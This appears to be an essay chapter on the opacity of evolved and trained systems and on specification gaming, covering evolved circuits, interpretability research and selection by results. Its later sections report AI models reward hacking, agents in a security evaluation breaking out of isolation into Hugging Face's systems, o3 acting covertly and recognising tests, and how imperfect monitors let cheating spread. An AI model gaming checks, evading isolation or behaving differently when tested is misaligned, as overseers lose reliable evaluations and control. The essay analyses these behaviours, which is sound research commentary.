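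Lem refused the highest regulator for different reasons than the later writers. The box pursues the aim its builders gave it, a stable economy with a high standard of living, but the means it finds cause harm. It might even lower people's intelligence, because clever people are harder to regulate (p. 106). Yudkowsky and Soares also expect harm as a side effect, but from a system whose aims nobody chose. Lem dismissed a revolt of thinking machines as an old myth (p. 92), though he did expect dangers that nobody could yet imagine (p. 93).

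The other difference is that Lem's objection is political. He wrote that a society cannot give up deciding its own fate, even to a regulator whose goals match its own at the start (p. 108). If engineers could explain every part of the machine, that would answer Amodei's complaint about ignorance but not Lem's objection.

The later argument applies less strongly to the information farm, because a physicist could examine a translated theory before anyone relied on it. The carriers that supply only the positions of gravitating bodies are an exception. A navigator's only reason to trust the next position would be that the earlier ones had been right.

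## Can a bred or trained system be understood afterwards?

A navigator who knows only a carrier's past successes would have better reason to trust its next position if somebody could find out how the carrier works. People disagree about whether anyone can do that with a bred or trained system. Lem supported two different answers, writing in one place that the builders of a black box don't need to know how it works and in another that nobody can know. Amodei expects researchers to diagnose models from the inside within several years, so he regards the ignorance as temporary.

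Lillicrap and Kording (2019) left the question open in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* They wrote that people may one day find a compact description of how a trained network works, or that this may be impossible, in which case researchers could look for a proof of that. Perhaps only a machine more intelligent than people could understand such a network.

The owner of a network can read every weight and measure anything inside it, yet Lillicrap and Kording knew nobody who felt they grasped how such a network tells a cat from a dog. So understanding must be more than having all the facts. Engineers usually want to understand a system for a purpose, such as predicting what it will do in untested conditions or repairing one fault without causing another. A person can understand a system well enough for one purpose and not for another, as happened with a circuit that evolved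 on a chip in the 1990s.

### Thompson's evolved circuit

Adrian Thompson evolved the circuit in an experiment at the University of Sussex. In *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, Thompson (1996) described it as the first circuit evolved directly on a field-programmable gate array, a chip that engineers can rewire by sending it a string of bits. Thompson's chip had 64 rows of 64 cells, and each cell could combine signals from its four neighbours and pass on the result. He used one corner of 10 by 10 cells. A string of 1,800 bits determined what those hundred cells did and how they connected, which allows about 10⁵⁴² settings.

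The circuit had to distinguish two tones, square waves of 1 kHz and 10 kHz, by holding its output at 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. An engineer would normally time the waves with a clock or filter them with components outside the chip, but Thompson provided neither. A cell responds within a few nanoseconds, while one cycle of the slower wave lasts a millisecond. The circuit therefore had to measure times far longer than its cells' response times, which many people thought impossible.

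The computer began with 50 random strings. It loaded each one onto the chip, played ten half-second bursts of two tones in random order, and scored how much the average output differed between the two tones. It copied the best string unchanged into the next generation. To make the other 49, it chose parents by rank, usually combined two of them, and changed an average of 2.7 bits per string. At five seconds a test, 5,000 generations took between two and three weeks.

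Thompson had to choose the score carefully. Earlier attempts had failed when the score recorded only whether the output was above or below a threshold, because small improvements then did not raise the score. Lem's sieves have the same defect, since they reject a nearly right carrier along with a hopeless one. Thompson also adjusted the score to give zero to circuits that merely passed their input through, because the search otherwise got stuck on them.

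The best circuit in the first generation produced a constant 5 volts whatever the input. After 220 generations, the best one mostly copied its input to its output. By generation 2,550, the output had a shape that Thompson said would look "utterly absurd to a digital designer". At generation 3,500, it looked perfect on the oscilloscope apart from rare spikes, which were gone by about generation 4,100.

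Thompson then tried to find out which cells the circuit needed. About half of the circuit had no path of wires leading to the output, so he set that half aside. Next, a program held one cell after another at a constant value and left it that way if performance did not suffer. Only 32 cells turned out to matter. Some of these had no connection through which they could affect the output, yet holding one of them constant badly damaged the circuit's performance. Thompson suggested that such cells influenced their neighbours through the shared power supply or through electromagnetic fields.

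The circuit was also sensitive to temperature. It worked perfectly over the 10 °C range, centred on about 31 °C, that the chip had been exposed to during the experiment. When Thompson heated the chip to 43 °C with a 60-watt light bulb, the output for the higher tone began to flicker. When he cooled it to 23.5 °C by opening the laboratory windows, the output for the lower tone began to flicker. He also loaded the circuit onto another part of the chip, where its score fell by about 7 per cent, but a hundred more generations restored perfect performance there.

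Human designers make a circuit understandable by dividing it into parts and limiting how the parts can affect one another. Thompson set no such limits, and because the computer scored circuits on a real chip, it could keep any physical effect that helped. He thought the result used much less silicon than a human designer would need. If he was right, the lack of limits helped make the circuit both efficient and hard to understand.

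### What later tests explained

Engineers later explained most of the circuit. They began by treating each cell as an ordinary logic gate, which let them divide the circuit into three parts with feedback loops. When the input wave goes high, the loops in two of these parts settle into a fixed state within 20 nanoseconds, while the third part holds the output steady. The wave stays high for 50 microseconds for one tone and 500 for the other, so the circuit is idle for nearly all of that time. Yet within 200 nanoseconds of the wave's fall, the output responds correctly to how long the wave was high.

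The engineers looked for hidden activity that might be keeping time. The chip's power consumption dropped to its resting level during the high half, and neither their probes nor a detector for very short pulses found anything. Neither a simulation nor a copy of the circuit that they built from separate chips reproduced the behaviour. They then examined the circuit's ancestors. The earliest ancestor that responded to frequency at all oscillated after each pulse at one of two speeds, depending on how long the pulse had lasted.

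The engineers concluded that the length of the pulse changes the state from which one part of the circuit starts to oscillate. The other parts turn this small difference into a steady output. The unconnected cells lie on or beside the paths where timing matters most and slightly alter the delays. The engineers couldn't explain how an idle circuit keeps a trace of the pulse's length. They guessed that electric charge slowly builds up or leaks away somewhere in the chip.

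Although incomplete, this explanation showed that the circuit is very unlikely to start behaving differently after long use, because every high half of the wave resets it to the same fixed state. Circuits with feedback loops can change suddenly after working well for a long time, and five-second tests would probably miss that, so a record of good results could not have supported the conclusion as securely. The explanation was less useful for predicting how well the circuit would work on another chip of the same model, where its performance declined, because that depends on the effect nobody had identified.

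Evolved circuits can be hard to explain even when they don't rely on strange physical effects. According to Salon's *When machines breed* (2004), the researchers Bird and Layzell, whose attempt to evolve oscillators also produced a radio receiver, often could not explain even the circuits that stayed within the rules.

### The ST5 antenna

NASA's Space Technology 5 mission, or ST5, needed antennas for three satellites about half a metre across. Each antenna had to weigh less than 165 grams, fit into a cylinder 15 centimetres high and wide, and radiate well over a wide range of angles.

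In *Evolutionary Design of an X-Band Antenna for NASA's Space Technology 5 Mission* (2003), Lohn, Linden and colleagues bred short programs for building an antenna. One command added a piece of wire, and others changed the direction of the next piece. Each program built one arm, which the computer copied three times to make a four-armed antenna. A standard simulator then calculated how the antenna would radiate. The computer repeated the calculation with small random errors in the angles and wire thickness and counted only the worst result, so that a design would not depend on perfect manufacture. The best antenna met the requirements and had an "unusual organic-looking structure" that the team thought experts would probably not have produced.

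That antenna did not fly. The NASA summary *Computer-Automated Evolution of Spacecraft X-Band Antennas* records that the mission's requirements changed during flight-qualification testing. The satellites would now orbit lower and had to communicate in directions the original requirements had not covered. Linden, Hornby and colleagues knew the four-armed design would fail because its symmetry cancels the signal along its own axis. They changed the scoring and searched for a single-armed antenna, and had a new design within a month. It met the new requirements in a test chamber and went into space on 22 March 2006.

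The team measured 38 per cent efficiency with two conventional antennas on a mock-up of the satellite, and 93 per cent with two evolved ones. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the contractor had designed the conventional antenna for high performance at a narrower range of angles.

No engineer reasoned out the bends in the antenna's wire, and it might be hard to say what any one of them is for. But physicists have known since the nineteenth century how currents in a wire produce radio waves, so an engineer can simulate the finished shape and calculate how it will radiate, even at an angle or frequency that the scoring never included. A full explanation of why the shape works would therefore add little practical value. Engineers could not simulate Thompson's circuit in this way, because the simulators left out the effect it relied on.

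A trained network resembles the antenna because its output depends only on the numbers and operations in its description. It has no counterpart to the unconnected cells, and a computer can repeat its calculation step by step. But the antenna is far easier to test across its possible uses. Lohn and colleagues scored each antenna in about 800 directions at two frequencies, and an antenna's signal changes gradually from one direction to the next. A language model can receive far too many messages for anyone to try them all, and changing a single word can completely change its answer. Predicting its answers therefore requires a shorter account of how the network produces them.

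### A network that adds by turning hands

Interpretability researchers usually look for such an account in three steps. First, they search the network's activity, the numbers its units produce in response to an input, for directions that stand for some quantity or concept. A direction is a set of fixed proportions in which units rise and fall together. Next, they trace through the weights how activity in one direction raises or lowers activity in others. Finally, they suppress or change a direction and check whether the output changes as their account predicts. Without this last step, they might be describing a pattern that has no effect on the output.

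Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) report one of the most complete results of this kind in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*. They trained a small network to add pairs of numbers from 0 to 112, starting again from 0 on reaching 113, like a clock, so that 100 + 50 gives 37. The network was a transformer, the design that language models use, but with only one layer. It saw 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs in training.

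The researchers found that it adds by rotation. An ordinary clock face with 0 in place of 12 shows the method on a small scale. The sum 9 + 5 should give 2. The hour hand moves 30° an hour, so 9 lies at 270° and 5 at 150°. The network represents each position by its cosine and sine, which are 0 and −1 for the first number and −0.87 and 0.5 for the second. It combines them using two rules of trigonometry:

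cos(*a* + *b*) = cos *a* cos *b* − sin *a* sin *b* = 0 × (−0.87) − (−1) × 0.5 = 0.5

sin(*a* + *b*) = sin *a* cos *b* + cos *a* sin *b* = (−1) × (−0.87) + 0 × 0.5 = 0.87

The angle with this cosine and sine is 60°, which is 2 o'clock. The network then scores every possible answer by the cosine of the angle between that answer and the result. The answer 2 scores 1, but 1 and 3 are only 30° away and score 0.87, so a small error could tip the decision. A second hand that moves 150° an hour helps to separate them. It also points to 2, but it gives very different scores to the neighbours:

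| Answer | Score from the 30° hand | Score from the 150° hand | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 or 3 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0 |
| 0 or 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 7 or 9 | −0.87 | 0.87 | 0 |
| 8 | −1 | −1 | −2 |

"Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability" examines a small network trained to add two numbers and give the remainder after dividing by 113. The network uses the equivalent of five clock hands, which go round 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 times as the numbers run from 0 to 113. Each hand scores every possible answer, from 1 for the right one down to about −1. With a single hand, some wrong answer would always score 0.998, almost the same as the right one. If all five hands count equally, the right answer scores 5, no wrong answer scores more than about 2.6, and the numbers next to the right answer score about −2.

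Nanda and colleagues found the hands by breaking the network's activity down into waves of different frequencies. Only six of the 56 possible frequencies were strong in the first stage of the network, and later stages used five of those. In the middle of the network, 433 of the 512 units mostly followed a single frequency. Ten directions fed the final scores, two for each hand, and the two formulas above accounted for between 93 and 98 per cent of the variation along each direction.

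They then removed frequencies from the network's final scores. Removing any one of the five sharply increased the network's error, but removing any other frequency did no harm. Removing everything except the five reduced the error by 70 per cent. The simplified account was therefore more accurate at addition than the network it described, because it left out activity that only increased the error.

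The researchers also followed the network through training. It soon learned the sums it had been shown but failed on new ones until about the ten-thousandth round, when it rapidly became almost perfect. Researchers call this late improvement "grokking". According to *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), somebody discovered it after forgetting to stop a training run before going on holiday. The rotation method took shape inside the network between rounds 1,400 and 9,400, but performance on new sums remained poor during that time, so the test results alone didn't show that the network was learning it.

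Internal measurements can therefore show a change before it appears in behaviour. But Nanda and colleagues knew which five frequencies to measure early in training only because they had already found them in the finished network. They also had no general way of predicting when the improvement would come.

*Clustering and Alignment* (2024) reports that Zhong and colleagues found networks using two different methods for this task, which they called "Clock" and "Pizza". Both methods produce the right sums, so correct answers alone cannot show which one a network uses. Ashby's investigator faced the same problem with relay networks, but researchers who can look at the weights can solve it.

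The example is favourable to interpretability because the network is tiny and mathematicians already knew the formulas. Even so, Nanda and colleagues needed a lot of manual work for a single task, and they thought larger models would require automatic methods. If a network had found a method that no mathematician knew, the researchers might have seen the same kind of regular waves without recognising what they were for.

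### Tracing a language model's answers

In a language model, a single unit often responds to several unrelated things. One likely reason is that the model represents more concepts than it has units. For example, two units can represent three concepts as directions 120° apart: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). If only one concept is present at a time, the units' combined activity identifies it by matching one direction much better than the others. But the first unit takes part in all three, so its activity alone has no single meaning.

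Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), most of them Anthropic researchers, tried to get round this problem in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024, by training a second, more readable network to imitate part of it. This second network has 30 million "features", artificial units that are each active on only a few inputs. The researchers labelled features by looking at passages of text that activated them. For a given prompt, they traced which features raised or lowered the activity of others, discarded the weak connections and grouped related features by hand. They then tested the resulting diagram by changing the corresponding activity in the original model.

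In their introductory example, the researchers ask the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. It answers "Austin", which it could have memorised as a phrase. They found that features for Dallas activated features for Texas, and that these combined with features for "capital" to produce the answer, although a more direct route from Dallas to Austin was also active. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the model named other state capitals. When they replaced the Texas features with features for California, taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, it answered "Sacramento", which a memorised phrase alone would not explain.

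In another example, the model wrote a line of verse ending in "rabbit" to rhyme with "grab it". Features for "rabbit" were active before the model had written the first word of the line, and suppressing them at that point changed the ending. So a system trained to predict one word at a time can select a word several places ahead. But the researchers found features for planned words in only about half the poems they examined. The model may not always plan, or their tools may have missed some plans.

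Lindsey and colleagues estimated that the method gave them what they judged to be "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They stressed that even these successful examples covered only a small part of what the model was doing. The readable network imitates the original imperfectly, and the method does not explain the original's attention patterns, which control how information moves between words. The one-quarter figure describes one small model and the tools of early 2025, so it shouldn't be taken as a limit on what later researchers can explain.

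A more basic difficulty with using this method to establish that a model is safe is that it only explains the answer to a prompt somebody has already chosen. If one message in a billion leads a model to do something dangerous, researchers could learn a lot from the diagram for that message, but they would have to find the message first. They would do better to find a dangerous mechanism in the weights and then work out what activates it.

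Reading a model's written reasoning takes much less work than tracing its internal computation. Many language models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and people or other programs can check these steps for signs of deceit. When a problem is too long for the model to solve in a single pass, it has to write down partial results and use them, so the text is part of the calculation. But the model that Lindsey and colleagues studied could get from Dallas to Austin, the capital of Texas, without writing down a step about Texas. They found that it often carried out several steps internally to produce a single word, and that their method could sometimes reveal worrying reasoning that was not clear from its responses.

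A model's written reasoning is also output, so training can change it. If trainers reward reasoning that looks harmless, the model may learn to write harmless-looking text without changing the calculation behind its answer. Reading the reasoning is still worthwhile because an openly stated bad intention is a useful warning, but the absence of one is much weaker evidence that the model has none.

Researchers in the field do not claim to have solved opacity. Lindsey, Batson and Nanda co-wrote *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) with more than twenty others from companies and universities, including Sharkey. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* describes the field as "pre-paradigmatic", with a growing number of results but little agreement on a general framework. Lindsey and colleagues used the same word. They hypothesised that features are the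 basic units of a model's computation, but called their own notion of a feature "fuzzy".

### Understanding the training instead

Lillicrap and Kording argued that people should not expect a short account of a large network. They defined meaningful understanding largely in terms of compression. Noughts and crosses has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules will never lose. Nobody has found such a short set of rules for Go. Its players have written instructional books for centuries, but any small set of rules still leaves out much that would improve play. Networks that play Go well must somehow contain this complexity.

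The ability to recognise objects may be even harder to compress, because so much of what people know about the world consists of separate facts. Nobody could derive from a general principle, for example, that balloons are made of rubber or foil, or that children and clowns often hold them. Researchers can shrink networks that sort a standard collection of photographs to about 100,000 adjustable numbers without losing much accuracy, but it is hard to shrink them much further, and people can't understand the smaller versions either.

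The training procedure, by contrast, fits in a few pages of code. It specifies how the units are arranged, which error the training should reduce and how the weights change. Lillicrap and Kording concluded that people best understand a network through these principles, at least for now. Engineers who know them can build a variant for a different task, which they could hardly do if they had only a finished network and didn't know how it had learned. Similarly, biologists understand natural selection but have no short account of everything in an elephant.

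This kind of understanding helps people who build networks more than people who have to decide whether to trust one. A lender who knows the training rule still can't tell an applicant why the network refused the mortgage. Knowing that a network was trained on clock arithmetic isn't enough to determine whether it uses the Clock or the Pizza algorithm. A short procedure can also have results that are hard to follow. According to *Clustering and Alignment*, in the small case of simple arithmetic, researchers could explain the methods that finished networks use better than they could explain how training had led to them.

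Compression is also too strict a standard for many purposes. A telephone directory with 50,000 numbers is almost impossible to compress into a few rules, but anyone can learn how to look up a number. In the Dallas example, the model had to store the fact that Dallas is in Texas, but the researchers could explain how it used that fact without listing everything else it had stored. Lillicrap and Kording could reply that a Go player's judgment is less like a directory, because the complexity lies in how the player weighs a position and not only in facts. They may be right, in which case some abilities could remain opaque while people come to understand others in the same network.

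Even if someone proved that no short account of a network exists, some questions about it might still be answerable. The engineers who studied Thompson's circuit never explained its timing, but they still showed that its behaviour was unlikely to change after long use. For a language model, people may care most about a few questions of this kind, such as whether it has a mechanism for behaving differently when it detects a test.

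### Predicting behaviour from the inside

The most convincing evidence that someone understands a network would be that they can correctly predict behaviour nobody has seen from its internals alone. In the clock example, suppose the 150° hand stops working. Someone who knows the network's method can predict that, where the answer should be 2, the most likely mistakes are 1 and 3. They could not predict this if they knew only that the network has always added correctly. If the 30° hand fails instead, the most likely mistakes are 7 and 9, which nobody would guess by assuming that small errors lead to nearby answers.

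Replacing Texas with California was a step towards such a test on a language model, since the diagram implied that the answer would change to Sacramento. But the researchers chose a case in which their method had worked, and they altered the model to get the result. A stricter test would use an unaltered model and prompts chosen by somebody else. One group would study the weights and internal activity and write down which kinds of prompt would make the model fail, and how. Another group would make the same predictions with the same time and money, but could only question the model. A referee would then run new prompts and compare the results with both groups' predictions.

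If the group working from the inside did clearly better, and kept doing so as models grew, that would be strong evidence that people can remove much of the opacity. Repeated failure would support Lillicrap and Kording's doubts, though better tools might still reverse the result. If the groups did equally well, people could understand something of the model's workings, but questioning it would be the easier way to predict what it does.

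## Does selecting by results produce what was wanted?

Nobody can yet examine the inside of a large network and predict everything it will do, so its makers choose between versions mainly by their results. Selection keeps whatever does best on some measure, and that measure may differ from what people wanted. Norbert Wiener, the author of *Cybernetics*, warned about this difference before Lem wrote *Summa*.

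### Wiener and Samuel

*Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960), published in *Science*, argues that machines can produce things people have not put into them, contrary to common belief. Its main evidence is a checkers program developed at IBM. The program judged each possible move by numerically weighted features, such as pieces gained and freedom of movement. It periodically reviewed earlier games to find weights that fitted the wins better than the losses. After ten to twenty hours of play and training, it could beat the person who had programmed it.

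Wiener accepted that people might eventually understand any machine they built, but perhaps only long after it had finished its work. This worried him most where machines act fast and people cannot undo the results. A machine that decides when to launch missiles cannot learn from real nuclear wars, so it would have to learn from war games. If the rules for winning the game differ from what the country wants, the machine may win "a nominal victory on points" while destroying the country. In a milder example, a factory's program maximises bottle output, and the owner goes bankrupt because the factory makes six months' worth of bottles that nobody will buy before he learns that he should have stopped production.

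Wiener compared such machines to the magic in W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", in which a man wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death. He concluded that people had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". Freethink's *AI doomerism isn’t new. Meet the original alarmist* quotes an essay he drafted for the *New York Times* in 1949, in which he had already predicted that machines would do what people asked and not what they ought to have asked.

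Arthur Samuel, who had written the checkers program, replied in *Science* that September. In a passage reprinted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he insisted that "a machine is not a genie" and has no will. He argued that any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or subsidiary ones that follow from them by rules the programmer wrote. Samuel (1962), in *Artificial Intelligence*, called the subject neither a myth nor a threat to man. Samuel (1981) still held this view in draft comments on an older paper of Wiener's, where he wrote of an "almost paranoid obsession" with the dangers of automation and complained that Wiener's followers blamed the computer for human failings.

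Samuel was right that the checkers program had no will, but this doesn't answer the warning. The owner of the bottle factory wanted to make money, but he put in an instruction to make as many bottles as possible and went bankrupt. This is true even though the blame may be entirely his, as Samuel would say. Samuel's own experience was also unusually reassuring, because people only want a checkers program to win, so the measure and the aim are the same. According to *Arthur Samuel*, a tribute to him as a pioneer of machine learning, players also had many volumes of annotated games in which experts had separated the good moves from the bad.

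Lem imagined the same thing happening to a national economy. One company's regulator performs "its set task too well" and bankrupts every competitor, and the economy collapses (p. 102). He cited a similar warning by Wiener in the new edition of *Cybernetics* (p. 103). He also asked whether the brain of Beer's steel mill should maximise production or profit, and whether it should turn the mill into a plastics factory if people stopped needing steel (p. 101). In an ordinary year, the choice between production and profit might make little difference, since a mill that sells all its steel can increase both together. Selecting regulators only by their results in ordinary years therefore could not distinguish one that pursued profit from one that pursued production.

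### What the sieves leave open

Even with the right measure, tests cover only some of the cases. In the toy farm for falling bodies, the sieves compare each carrier with the ball after one, two and three seconds. Consider all the carriers that grow according to this formula, where *c* can be any number:

*d* = 4.9*t*² + *c*(*t* − 1)(*t* − 2)(*t* − 3)

The second part is zero at each of the three tests, so every one of these carriers passes, whatever the value of *c*. After four seconds, the three brackets are 3, 2 and 1, and the carrier is wrong by 6*c* metres. The fifth carrier in the original example had *c* = 1. Infinitely many other values are possible, and only the carrier with *c* = 0 follows the ball.

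| Value of *c* | Error after 2.5 s | Error after 4 s | Error after 5 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 m | 0 m | 0 m |
| 0.01 | −0.004 m | 0.06 m | 0.24 m |
| 1 | −0.375 m | 6 m | 24 m |
| −2 | 0.75 m | −12 m | −48 m |

The errors are small between the tested cases and grow quickly outside their range, so a good record is better evidence about cases within that range than about cases beyond it.

Adding a sieve at four seconds removes every carrier in the family except the correct one. But a carrier with the extra part *c*(*t* − 1)(*t* − 2)(*t* − 3)(*t* − 4) passes all four sieves, and after five seconds it is wrong by 24*c* metres. With each new sieve, the wrong carriers that survive must be more complicated, so chemists are less likely to have made one by accident, but no finite number of sieves excludes them all. Instruments also have a margin of error. If the sieve at four seconds accepts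 anything within ten centimetres, a carrier from the original family with *c* equal to one sixtieth gets through, and after ten seconds it is wrong by 8.4 metres.

Choosing the moments at random also helps, because the carriers could not have been fitted to them beforehand. A carrier with a particular *c* is exactly right at only three moments, so a random fourth will show that it is wrong unless the error is too small for the instruments to register. Random choice won't reveal errors at moments the farm's operators never sample, such as those after the ball has landed.

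Another remedy scientists use is to prefer the simplest candidate that fits. Here that is 4.9*t*², which is correct until the ball lands. If the tower is 100 metres high, the ball reaches the ground after about four and a half seconds and stays there. The simple carrier passes sieves at one, two, three and four seconds, but at five seconds it gives a position 22.5 metres below the ground. Simplicity also depends on how the candidates are described. The formula with *c* = 0 is shorter on paper, but the farm breeds molecules, and the molecule that grows as 4.9*t*² might be no simpler than its rivals.

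All these remedies make a wrong survivor less likely. Ruling one out would require a reason to think that the untested cases resemble the tested ones. A physicist has such a reason for falling balls because he knows about gravity, air and the ground, but the sieves cannot provide one.

### Designs that met the measure

People who breed programs and machines have run into this difficulty many times. For *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), Lehman, Clune and colleagues collected first-hand accounts from researchers in the field and chose 32 from 90 submissions. They chose accounts that were surprising, so the collection can't show how often selection goes wrong. They judged that the most common surprise was probably a gap between what researchers meant to select and what they actually selected.

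In 1994 Karl Sims bred simulated creatures made of connected blocks, with small neural networks to move their joints. He scored each one by its average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds, hoping they would evolve legs or wriggle like snakes. Instead, they evolved to be tall and stiff and to fall over, because falling is fast. Some also somersaulted to travel further. Sims stopped this by letting each creature settle before measuring its speed.

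Peter Krcah later bred creatures to jump, scoring them by the greatest height their centre of gravity reached. Some grew into towers and stood still. He changed the score to the greatest height reached by whichever block had started lowest, and some creatures then appeared to jump nearly ten times as high as before. When he watched them, he saw that each was a long pole with large blocks on top. It kicked its foot off the ground and fell head first, which swung the foot up into the air. The foot had started as the lowest block, so the fall earned a high score.

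The second case concerns GenProg, software that repairs programs by breeding changed versions and keeping those that pass the most tests. Researchers gave it a faulty program for sorting numbers, with tests that checked whether the output was in order. GenProg produced a version that always returned an empty list, which contains nothing out of order. In another experiment, the score depended on how closely a program's output matched the correct answers stored in files. One candidate deleted the files, and the scoring program then gave every candidate full marks, though all of them were still broken.

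Charles Ofria studied digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves and mutate, to learn how they adapt to frequent mutations. To exclude other improvements, he tested each mutant in a separate environment and removed it if it copied itself faster than its parent. The rate of copying stayed constant for a while, then began to rise. Ofria found that the test environment always supplied the same inputs. The organisms had evolved to stop copying themselves when those inputs appeared, so they passed the test and copied quickly everywhere else.

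He then gave the test the same random inputs as the normal environment. Doing the tasks sped the organisms up, but they evolved to do them only some of the time. An organism that did them half the time had an even chance of passing a test. Ten tests in a row would have reduced that chance to about one in a thousand, but an organism that did the tasks one time in twenty would still pass all ten about 60 per cent of the time. Repeated testing limits the size of the fault but does not remove it. Ofria finally succeeded by following each line of descent in the normal environment and removing any organism that copied faster than its ancestors.

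These organisms were short programs that could not intend anything. Variation and selection alone produced behaviour that would look like deceit in a person, so similar behaviour in a more capable system does not by itself prove that the system wants to deceive.

The cases also count against relying on simplicity because, as Lehman and colleagues point out, a loophole is often simpler than the task. Falling takes less machinery than walking, and returning an empty list takes less code than sorting. In another of their examples, Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune wanted networks to learn which objects were food and which were poison. Some of the best networks had almost no connections and ignored nearly everything they could sense. The experimenters had presented food and poison in strict alternation, so a network only had to do the opposite of whatever had last been right. A preference for simple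 candidates picks out the right law for the falling ball, but here it would have favoured these networks over any that learned.

### Cheating and test awareness in current models

When a trained network does this, researchers call it reward hacking. The network scores well on the measure used in training or testing without doing what the measure was meant to assess. Reward hacking is now common enough to affect measurements of what models can do.

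METR, an organisation that tests the abilities of AI models, reports the length of task that a model can complete half the time. It calls this the model's "time horizon" and measures it by how long a skilled person would need for the task. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the result depended on how it scored the attempts in which the model had cheated, and METR did not regard its figures as robust. Suppose a model attempts ten tasks that would each take a skilled person four hours. It completes four properly, cheats on three and fails three. If cheating counts as success, the model succeeds on seven tasks out of ten and its horizon is above four hours. If cheating counts as failure, it succeeds on four out of ten and its horizon is below four hours. Leaving out the three tasks on which it cheated gives four successes out of seven, which again puts the horizon above four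 hours. None of these choices is obviously wrong, because a model that cheats on a task may or may not have been able to do it honestly.

A more serious case followed in July, when OpenAI agents taking part in a cyber-security evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR thought the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers.

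Samuel's phrase about subsidiary intentions fits this well. An agent that wants a high score has a reason to find out how the scorer works, even if nobody gave it that second aim. The GenProg candidate deleted the answer files through a blind change to its code, whereas a capable agent can go looking for the scorer. However, METR inferred the agents' motives from what they did and wrote, and a model's written reasoning is an imperfect guide to what produced its behaviour. An evaluation of cyber security skill is also a poor guide to how often such agents would break into anything during ordinary work.

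The counterpart in AI models to the behaviour of Ofria's organisms is test awareness, the ability to recognise a test. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, studied it with OpenAI in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (September 2025). They measured covert actions, in which a model withholds or distorts information that matters to its task, and then trained OpenAI's model o3 to reason from written principles that forbid them. In a wide range of tests unlike those in training, the rate of covert actions fell from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent.

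But the model also wrote more often in its reasoning that it might be in a test. When the researchers removed these remarks from the reasoning, covert actions became more frequent, and when they added such remarks, covert actions became rarer. So part of the improvement may have come from recognising the tests. The experiment does not establish how large that part was in ordinary use, where a model has less reason to think it is being tested.

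### Selecting against the fault

A reduction from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent is still large, and the early experiments are also encouraging. Sims's creatures eventually swam and walked without exploiting errors in the simulation. In every GenProg case, the researchers eventually got properly repaired programs by changing the scoring or forbidding certain behaviour. Ofria also found a fix that worked. If selection by results produces a fault, people who notice the fault can usually select against it.

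People can remove cheating programs only if they detect the cheating. Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 versions of a program cheat, and that a monitor detects 80 of them. Removing those 80 leaves 920 versions, of which 20 cheat, so the share of cheats falls from 10 per cent to about 2 per cent. If the procedure stops there, it has done a lot of good. But the monitor cannot detect the remaining 20, so its reports will now show no cheating. If cheating brings a higher score, further selection will favour those 20. If their number doubles in each round while the number of honest versions stays at 900, cheats will outnumber honest versions after six rounds, by 1,280 to 900.

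Training changes one network instead of sorting a population, but the risk is similar, because training strengthens whatever scores well and escapes the monitor. Judging from the numbers, selecting against a fault is most likely to work if the monitor misses very little, if cheating brings little advantage, or if people stop selecting soon after removing the faults they can see.

Lem foresaw part of this. He thought that if an advisory board halted an economic regulator two or three times, the regulator would probably find another way to slow population growth, such as encouraging people to marry late or making small families profitable (p. 105). The board removes some of the ways the regulator can reach its goal, as Krcah did when he changed the score for jumping, but it doesn't change what the regulator is selecting for.

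### When it helps to test against the world

Lem's information farm has an advantage over most of these systems because its first sieves compare the carriers with the real phenomenon. Sims and Krcah measured creatures in a simulation, and GenProg scored programs with tests that people had written.

Selecting by real results instead of simulated ones can be a decisive advantage. In 1997 Robert Feldt tried to breed control software for stopping aircraft on the deck of an aircraft carrier. Almost at once he got programs with nearly perfect scores. They applied a force so large that the simulator couldn't store the number, which rolled over to zero, so the simulator recorded no strain on the aircraft or its pilot. One real landing would have exposed the error. William Punch, working with physicists, looked for arrangements of carbon atoms with low energy, and the search put all the atoms in the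 same place, which is impossible for real carbon. Lem's farm doesn't use a physics program, so an information carrier in it can't gain from an error in one.

Testing in the physical world does not correct mistakes in what people chose to measure. Jon Bird and Paul Layzell tried to breed an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular repeating signal. Graham-Rowe (2002), in *Radio emerges from the electronic soup*, reported that one of their circuits had instead become a radio receiver, which picked up a signal from nearby computers and passed it on. Bird and Layzell tested a physical circuit and measured a real signal, but they scored only whether the signal was present, not whether the circuit generated it. Moving the circuit to a room without computers would have revealed the difference.

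The two researchers were pleased with the result. In a passage quoted in FoAM's *adaptive machines*, they argue that only an unconstrained physical system in a real environment could have built itself a new sense organ this way. They knew of only one earlier device that had done so, an electrochemical "ear" by Gordon Pask. The same freedom allowed the circuit to do something nobody had thought of instead of what was intended, which a researcher looking for surprises may welcome but somebody who needs an oscillator will not.

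Lem's sieves have a loophole of the same kind. A molecule that sticks to everything would attach to the specks in every sieve, so it would survive without predicting anything. Blood tests have a similar problem when antibodies bind to the wrong substance, and laboratories use control samples to detect it. The farm could use a similar control by releasing specks that describe states that did not occur and discarding any molecule that attached to them.

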